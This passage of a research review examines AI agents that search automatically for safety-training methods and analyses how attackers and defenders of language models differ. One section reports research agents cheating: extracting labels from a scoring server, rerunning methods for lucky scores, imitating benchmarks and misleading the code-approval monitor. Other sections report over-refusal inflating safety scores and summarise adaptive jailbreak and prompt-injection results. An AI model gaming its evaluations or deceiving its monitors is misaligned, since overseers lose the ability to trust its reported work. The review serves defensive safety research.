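The gains also held on larger models, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters. As with the attack algorithms, the researchers reran the whole procedure on each new model. Four of the ten larger models came from a different family than the original, which makes the result more convincing.

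The researchers chose which leading method to test on the larger model by its score on the unseen benchmarks, then used the same benchmarks for that test. This could inflate the results slightly. If three methods were equally good, picking the one that scored best on about 200 questions would add about 3 points to its score by luck on the smaller model, and probably less on the larger one.

The audits don't have this problem, because Chen and colleagues didn't use them to choose any of the ten methods. They ran the audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a situation, talks to the model under test and tries to provoke the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played this role and rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case,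 and the larger models gave similar results.

### Searching on one benchmark

To find out whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated two of the searches with a single benchmark. In the first, on prompt injection, one team of agents optimized for Open Prompt Injection alone, and the researchers then tested its winning method on the other benchmarks in the set. Two of these come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to take over a model's answer (hijacking) or make it reveal a secret (extraction).

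| Benchmark | Used in this search | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | no | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | no | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | no | 69.4% |

The method kept almost all of its gain on InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests agents that use tools. This contradicts the conclusion Chen and colleagues draw from the two Tensor Trust results, that the method is specific to the surface features of one benchmark. Their chart includes the InjecAgent result, but their discussion does not mention it.

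InjecAgent was also the unseen benchmark for prompt injection in the main study. If the researchers had tested the one-benchmark method only there, it would have seemed to transfer almost perfectly. A single unseen benchmark can make transfer look much better or worse than it is. The comparison also doesn't show that a broader search would have transferred better, because the main search optimized for both Tensor Trust sets, so its gains there aren't evidence of transfer.

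The jailbreak experiment was much larger. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, and each team optimized for one of three benchmarks. Together they trained and scored 453 methods. The table shows how much of the headroom the median agent's best method closed on its own team's benchmark.

| Benchmark used in the search | Headroom closed there |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
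| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three scores it hadn't optimized. For all three teams, the average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. One score rose and the other two fell.

Chen and colleagues explain in the online version that this average combines two scores for how the model handles harmful requests with the share of harmless requests it answers. A method that made the model refuse more requests of both kinds could have an average near zero even if its gain on harmful requests transferred. But two of the three scores fell for every team, so at least one score for harmful requests must have fallen each time. The gains therefore didn't carry over reliably, even to benchmarks for the same failure.

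In the main study, by contrast, the jailbreak method found by searching on three benchmarks improved results on StrongREJECT, which the search hadn't used. Together, this result and the weaker DiscoGen result on tuning with more tasks support searching on several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many as possible because it is hard to predict which single benchmark would lead to a general method.

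### Gains from refusing more

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests. A method can therefore easily make a model appear safer by causing it to refuse harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. In the jailbreak experiment, an extra check rejected any method whose model answered fewer than 58% of a set of harmless prompts. One rejected model answered 6%.

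The rejected methods had much better safety scores. On HarmBench they closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. On StrongREJECT the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Without the check, the search would probably have chosen one of the rejected methods.

To detect over-refusal, a test has to include harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would do well on any benchmark of harmful requests, so adding more of these benchmarks or using the geometric mean wouldn't help. The attack search had a similar weakness, since GPT-5.5's shortcut worked on every random target and only a different task exposed it.

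Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they searched for methods that reduce ten kinds of harm at once. Twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. The search scored each trained model on 548 Petri conversations. An ordinary geometric mean would fall to zero if a single kind of harm didn't improve, so the researchers used

(n/10) · (c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ)^(1/n),

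where n is the number of kinds that improved and c₁ to cₙ are the percentages of headroom closed on them.

On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6, while the best rejected one scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten kinds of harm. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved over-refusal. On the 72-billion-parameter model, all 12 rejected methods that outscored the winner made the model refuse too much, and some also made it worse at mathematics.

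Both winners only just passed the over-refusal check. On a scale from 1 (no unjustified refusals) to 10, the 32-billion-parameter model's average rating was 1.01 before training and 1.05 with the winning method. The check accepts a method if the lower end of its confidence interval is no higher than a set limit, and here the two were equal to three decimal places. Several winners also lost nearly as much on IFEval as the capability check allowed. A search that rewards only safety can be expected to find methods that lose about as much on other measures as the checks allow.

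Chen and colleagues also ran a joint search on a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. It made more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours. The best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety headroom, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This result is far better than the earlier trial's on Sonnet 4, but the two tested different things. The agent searched directly on the model it was meant to improve, so its method didn't have to transfer from a smaller one. The 65% also comes from the same audit that the search optimized for, whereas the earlier trial used held-out data.

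### The top method and the median method

The top methods in this study may be no better than ordinary ones outside the search benchmarks. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking, using 100 three-turn conversations per method. The table gives average ratings, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
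| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner did no better than the median method. On prompt injection, the median method gave an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The benchmarks were useful for separating bad methods from good ones but much less useful for choosing among the good ones, as is true of many proxy tasks.

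Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations. By that point, the agents may have learned all they could from the search benchmarks, or the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn in half an hour. Returns may also diminish too gradually to detect with four methods per failure. Selection optimism could also contribute.

Another experiment adds evidence that the search score alone is a poor basis for choosing between good methods. The researchers reran two searches, accepting only methods that a language model judged sufficiently surprising. On sycophancy, the best search score rose from 23% to 34%, but the new method did worse in the audits and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the search score stayed at 41%, but the new method was much safer in the audits. With only one search per condition, the experiment is weak evidence about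 whether requiring novelty helps.

### Cheating by the agents

In the first study, the agents found many ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which were correct. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose.

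Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to exploit. Anthropic reports that they detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

Some of the shortcuts also worked on test problems that were harder or came from other sources. For instance, the most common answer can be a good guess on many collections of mathematics problems. A held-out test of the same task may therefore not reveal a shortcut, even when the problems are new.

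The second study gave the agents fewer opportunities. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, and a Claude monitor had to approve their code before each run. Afterwards, another monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and Chen and colleagues counted 39 (2.4%) as cheating. The categories overlap:

| Type of cheating | Cases |
|---|---|
| Rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score | 26 |
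| Writing training data that imitates a benchmark | 10 |
| Misleading the monitor that approves the code | 8 |

One agent described its reruns as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The agent was deliberately trying to benefit from selection optimism, but an honest search over about 150 methods benefits from it too. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three in its ranking, and none was among the ten that the researchers reported, so the kinds of cheating they detected don't explain the main results.

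The true number of cases could be higher, since the count includes only those the monitor noticed. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could hide its intentions better.

### Tasks that are hard to grade

Both studies chose problems with a numerical score, which much of alignment research lacks. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automating research without such a score could make a dangerous system look safe, even if the research agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge.

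One such task is deciding what a safety test implies about a system's behaviour in use. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause serious harm to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how relevant it is. Another such task is combining many results. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe provide much less evidence than they seem to if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

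Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors by AI agents to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors.

Chen and colleagues respond that they judged methods by benchmarks chosen in advance, so their results don't depend on open-ended human judgement. They also limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. This is a reasonable answer for those failures, but people still have to judge what the benchmarks should include. For example, the researchers foresaw over-refusal and added a check for it. Without that check, the highest-scoring methods would have been ones that made the models less useful.

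The concern about combining evidence also applies to their results. The tests on unseen benchmarks and on larger models used the same questions, and the auditor looked for the same causes of failure. The research agents, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models. These tests support one another less strongly than three independent tests would.

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason for caution but don't estimate how often undetected errors would occur. Anthropic hopes that better ways of learning from weak teachers could eventually help train agents for tasks that are hard to grade. Such a method would have to transfer from gradable tasks to ones where nobody can reliably measure success. Transfer can be poor even between gradable tasks, as the best idea scored 0.97 on chat but 0.47 on code. As a partial substitute, Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that experts can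 grade but non-experts can't. Non-experts would supervise the agents, and experts would then grade the work to find the errors the non-experts missed.

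## Why attackers and defenders need different kinds of transfer

If an attack algorithm and a safety method both work in 70% of new cases, the attacker may still gain more from that rate than the defender. A method found by search is reliable only under the conditions its benchmark represents. An attacker can often try a method on the actual target and search again if it fails, so one success is enough. A defender has to withstand attacks that people choose after the defence is finished, and no fixed set of tests represents those attacks.

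### Five attacks

If five attacks each transfer to a new target with probability 0.7, independently of one another, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 0.998. If another system's defence holds against each of five independent attacks with probability 0.7, the chance that it holds against all five is 0.7⁵, or 0.17.

An attack that works 70% of the time and a defence that holds 70% of the time must involve two different systems, because a defence facing that attack holds only 30% of the time. To have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, an attacker needs each attempt to work 21% of the time, while a defender needs to stop each attempt 93% of the time to have a 70% chance of stopping all five. With 100 attempts, the attacker needs a success rate of 1.2% per attempt and the defender needs 99.6%.

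But attacks are rarely independent. In *Claudini*, two agents working separately arrived at the same attack design. Agents that search for safety methods converge too. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of their agents' methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and that 95% of those against power seeking trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows both probabilities if attacks that share an idea succeed or fail together.

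| Distinct ideas among the five attacks | At least one attack works | Defence holds against all five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If all the attacks use the same idea, the extra ones don't help the attacker or hurt the defender. But dependence between attacks can also help the attacker. If two attacks each work on 70% of targets but never fail on the same one, together they work on every target. An attacker could search for such a pair, much as EoH-S searched for packing rules that cover one another's weaknesses.

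Real attempts fall between these extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections broke through that model's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Success was therefore 13 times as likely with 100 attempts as with one. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The 100 real attempts achieved about as much as 21 independent ones, either because the attacks were alike or because some test cases were much harder than others.

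### How far a benchmark result reaches

A method may work far beyond the conditions for which its benchmark score is evidence. The Learned Genetic Algorithm worked on problems with thousands of times as many variables as its training functions, and the attack algorithms from *Claudini* worked on a larger model and a different task. But nobody can count on this in advance. About 30% of the winning GPU programs failed on a single held-out configuration, and jailbreak defences developed on one benchmark didn't reliably improve results on others.

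Resistance to attack can also depend on where a model runs. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Testing only in the coding environment would not have revealed this weakness.

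Attackers and defenders both use methods that come from benchmarks, so neither can be sure those methods will work elsewhere. An attacker whose method fails usually loses only one attempt, but a defender may not learn of a failure until it has caused damage.

### Limits on repeated attempts

Attackers can sometimes practise without the real target. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained to test its own systems. The model practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent, including cutting a price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

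Without a good copy, the attacker has to practise on the target and may get caught. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the provider notices each failure with probability q and then blocks the attacker for good. The overall chance of success rises with the number of attempts, but it can't exceed

s / (s + (1 − s)q).

If s is 5%, this limit is 34% when the provider notices one failure in ten, and 10% when it notices half of them. Without detection, the attacker's chance of success would approach 100%. The limit disappears if the attacker can keep opening new accounts, or if the model's weights are public and anyone can attack it in private.

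Cost also matters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates for four leading models differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack that FAR.AI ran, and it found no general jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes general jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. But for biological misuse, experts took 40 times as long to find one in one model as in another released six months earlier. These results suggest that defenders can make attacks too expensive or time-consuming for many attackers without stopping all of them.

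An attacker may also need more than one success. A thief may need a password only once, but someone who wants help with a long project needs the model to comply repeatedly. If the project takes five requests and each independently has a 0.7 probability of getting through, the probability that all five get through is 0.17. The attacker is then in the same position as the defender in the first example.

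### Attacks aimed at a finished defence

Let s(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. A fixed test with n attacks measures the average

(1/n) Σ s(aᵢ, d),

while an attacker who adapts to the defence gets

max over a ∈ A of s(a, d),

where A contains every attack that this attacker has the time, money and skill to find. The average can be close to 0 while the maximum is close to 1.

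In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. On a subset of the tests, one automated method succeeded in 69% of cases, while people in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

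Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and didn't study how little would have been enough to break each defence. Their results show that fixed tests had greatly overstated how well these defences work, but not how often a typical criminal would get past them. They also assume that attackers know how a defence works, which is a standard assumption in computer security because designs tend to leak. Keeping the test attacks private, as opposed to the defence's design, stops developers from tuning a defence to the test, but it doesn't stop an attacker from finding something the test left out.

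Even a short exchange with the defender can help an attacker. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark in which an attacking model receives the defender's replies and changes its approach each round. On the first turn, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, so a test that stopped there would have made almost any defender look safe.

Newer models do much better on such tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If future scenarios and attackers were like those in the test, this would put the failure rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply to a better attacker. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, similarly says that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection give no guarantee against someone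 with a more sophisticated approach. He still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

### Searching for attacks and defences together

Defenders can also search for attacks, and they can start before release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automatically searches for weaknesses in its AI browser so that it can fix them before anyone exploits them. A company that hosts its own model can keep doing this after release, but a developer who has published a model's weights can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

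GPT-Red extends this into a joint search. The attacker earns a reward when its attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their original task. Because both sides keep learning, the attacker's benchmark changes as the defenders improve. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it had trained against but did worse against others, and it tended to settle on a few kinds of attack. Training against many different defenders reduced this problem. Broader searches helped packing rules in a similar way.

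OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI's project summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which a user types into the chat, succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. On attack types, datasets and domains that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks, and 89% in the best test. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second set included attacks chosen for their strength and some faulty test cases, but the defence was clearly weaker against attacks that differed from those in its training.

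*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison, using a 9-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks with tools. The attacker hides instructions in the tools' output and adjusts its next attempt based on how the model reacts. Both sides train against current and earlier versions of their opponent, so that the defender can still resist old attacks. The defender scores 1 for finishing a task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing and −1 if the attack succeeds, so it can't do well by refusing everything. In a final stage, the defender trains on recordings of stronger models that finished their tasks safely while under attack.

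| Defender's training | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tasks finished safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Joint search | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Joint search, then recordings | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training on fixed attacks removed most of the failures on fixed attacks but only a quarter of those on adaptive ones. The joint search alone was only slightly better. Most of the improvement came from adding the recordings, though the joint search contributed to that stage too. In a separate comparison, recordings made under fixed attacks reduced the untrained model's failure rate to 15.0%. Recordings made under attack from the jointly trained attackers reduced it to 6.0%. Using those recordings and starting from the jointly trained defender instead of the untrained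 model gave a failure rate of 0.25%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a new attacker against the final defender, and it succeeded at most 0.59% of the time. With eight attempts per case, spread over four attackers, the share of cases with at least one success rose from 0.25% to 4.97%. All of these attackers started from the same base model as the defender. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark in which GPT-5.4 writes the attacks, the attackers' success rate was 37.4% before training, 15.8% after the joint search and 14.1% after the recordings. The last stage had removed almost all failures in Zhang and colleagues' own test, but its effect on AgentLAB was small enough to be due to chance. AgentLAB uses different tasks as well as a different attacker, so it isn't clear which made the defence less effective.

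Other joint searches have run into similar limits. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that defenders from two earlier joint searches still failed against a newly evolved attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that its attackers tended to become less varied during joint training, which may leave the defender unprepared for unfamiliar attacks. In terms of the earlier table, such a defender has practised many times against one idea, and a new attacker may use a different one.

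### Defences with proofs

A certified defence comes with a proof that it withstands every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) develops one that runs a model on many copies of an input, each with random parts missing, and combines the results.

An invented example shows why this can give a guarantee. An input has 100 words, each copy keeps a random ten, and the system refuses the request if most copies lead to a refusal. An attacker changes three words. The share of possible copies that contain none of them is

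(90 · 89 · 88) / (100 · 99 · 98) = 0.73,

whichever three words the attacker picks. The change can therefore affect at most 27% of the copies. If 80% led to a refusal before, at least 53% still do, and the system still refuses. With four changed words, the guaranteed share falls to 45%, which is no longer a majority, so the proof doesn't apply.

With a provable defence, the defender no longer has to guess which attacks of the stated kind will come, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request. Running many copies also takes a lot of computation, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that provable defences often make a model less useful. Some don't need access to the model's internals, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents one that also works with closed models.

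In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that some wrappers, which rewrite an input before the model sees it, can't guarantee safety. Suppose a wrapper leaves all safe inputs unchanged, so that the model stays useful, and is continuous, meaning that it turns similar inputs into similar inputs. An input exactly on the border between safe and unsafe has safe inputs as close to it as we like. The wrapper leaves those unchanged, so by continuity it must leave the border input unchanged too, and it can't make every output strictly safe. Under stronger assumptions, some clearly unsafe inputs also get through. Text isn't continuous, but Bhatt and colleagues prove similar results without that assumption. Their proof doesn't cover defences that change the model's training or design, or that give up some usefulness.

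### When a defence can afford to fail

When a defender layers safeguards, only one of them has to stop an attack. If three independent safeguards each stop an attack with probability 0.7, it gets past all three with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. The system then withstands five independent attacks with probability 0.87, compared with 0.17 for a single safeguard. But safeguards can share weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks still got past several filters at once, although filters are useful against less skilled attackers. In the Opus 4.6 tests with a graphical interface, extra safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, far less than independent layers would have.

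How much a single failure matters depends on the harm it causes. If every successful scam message costs its victim about the same, a filter that stops 70% of them prevents about 70% of the losses, which makes it useful even though some get through. The defender needs to withstand every attack only when one success is intolerable, for example because an agent could delete a company's records. Limiting what the agent may do without a person's approval can reduce the harm from a successful attack enough that the defender no longer has to stop every one.

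Many safety methods don't face an attacker. Most people who ask a sycophantic model for advice aren't trying to defeat its training, so the right measure of a method that reduces sycophancy is its average over realistic conversations. A 70% transfer rate for such a method is about as useful as it sounds. A jailbreak defence with the same rate is much less useful, because attackers will keep looking for the 30% of cases where it fails.
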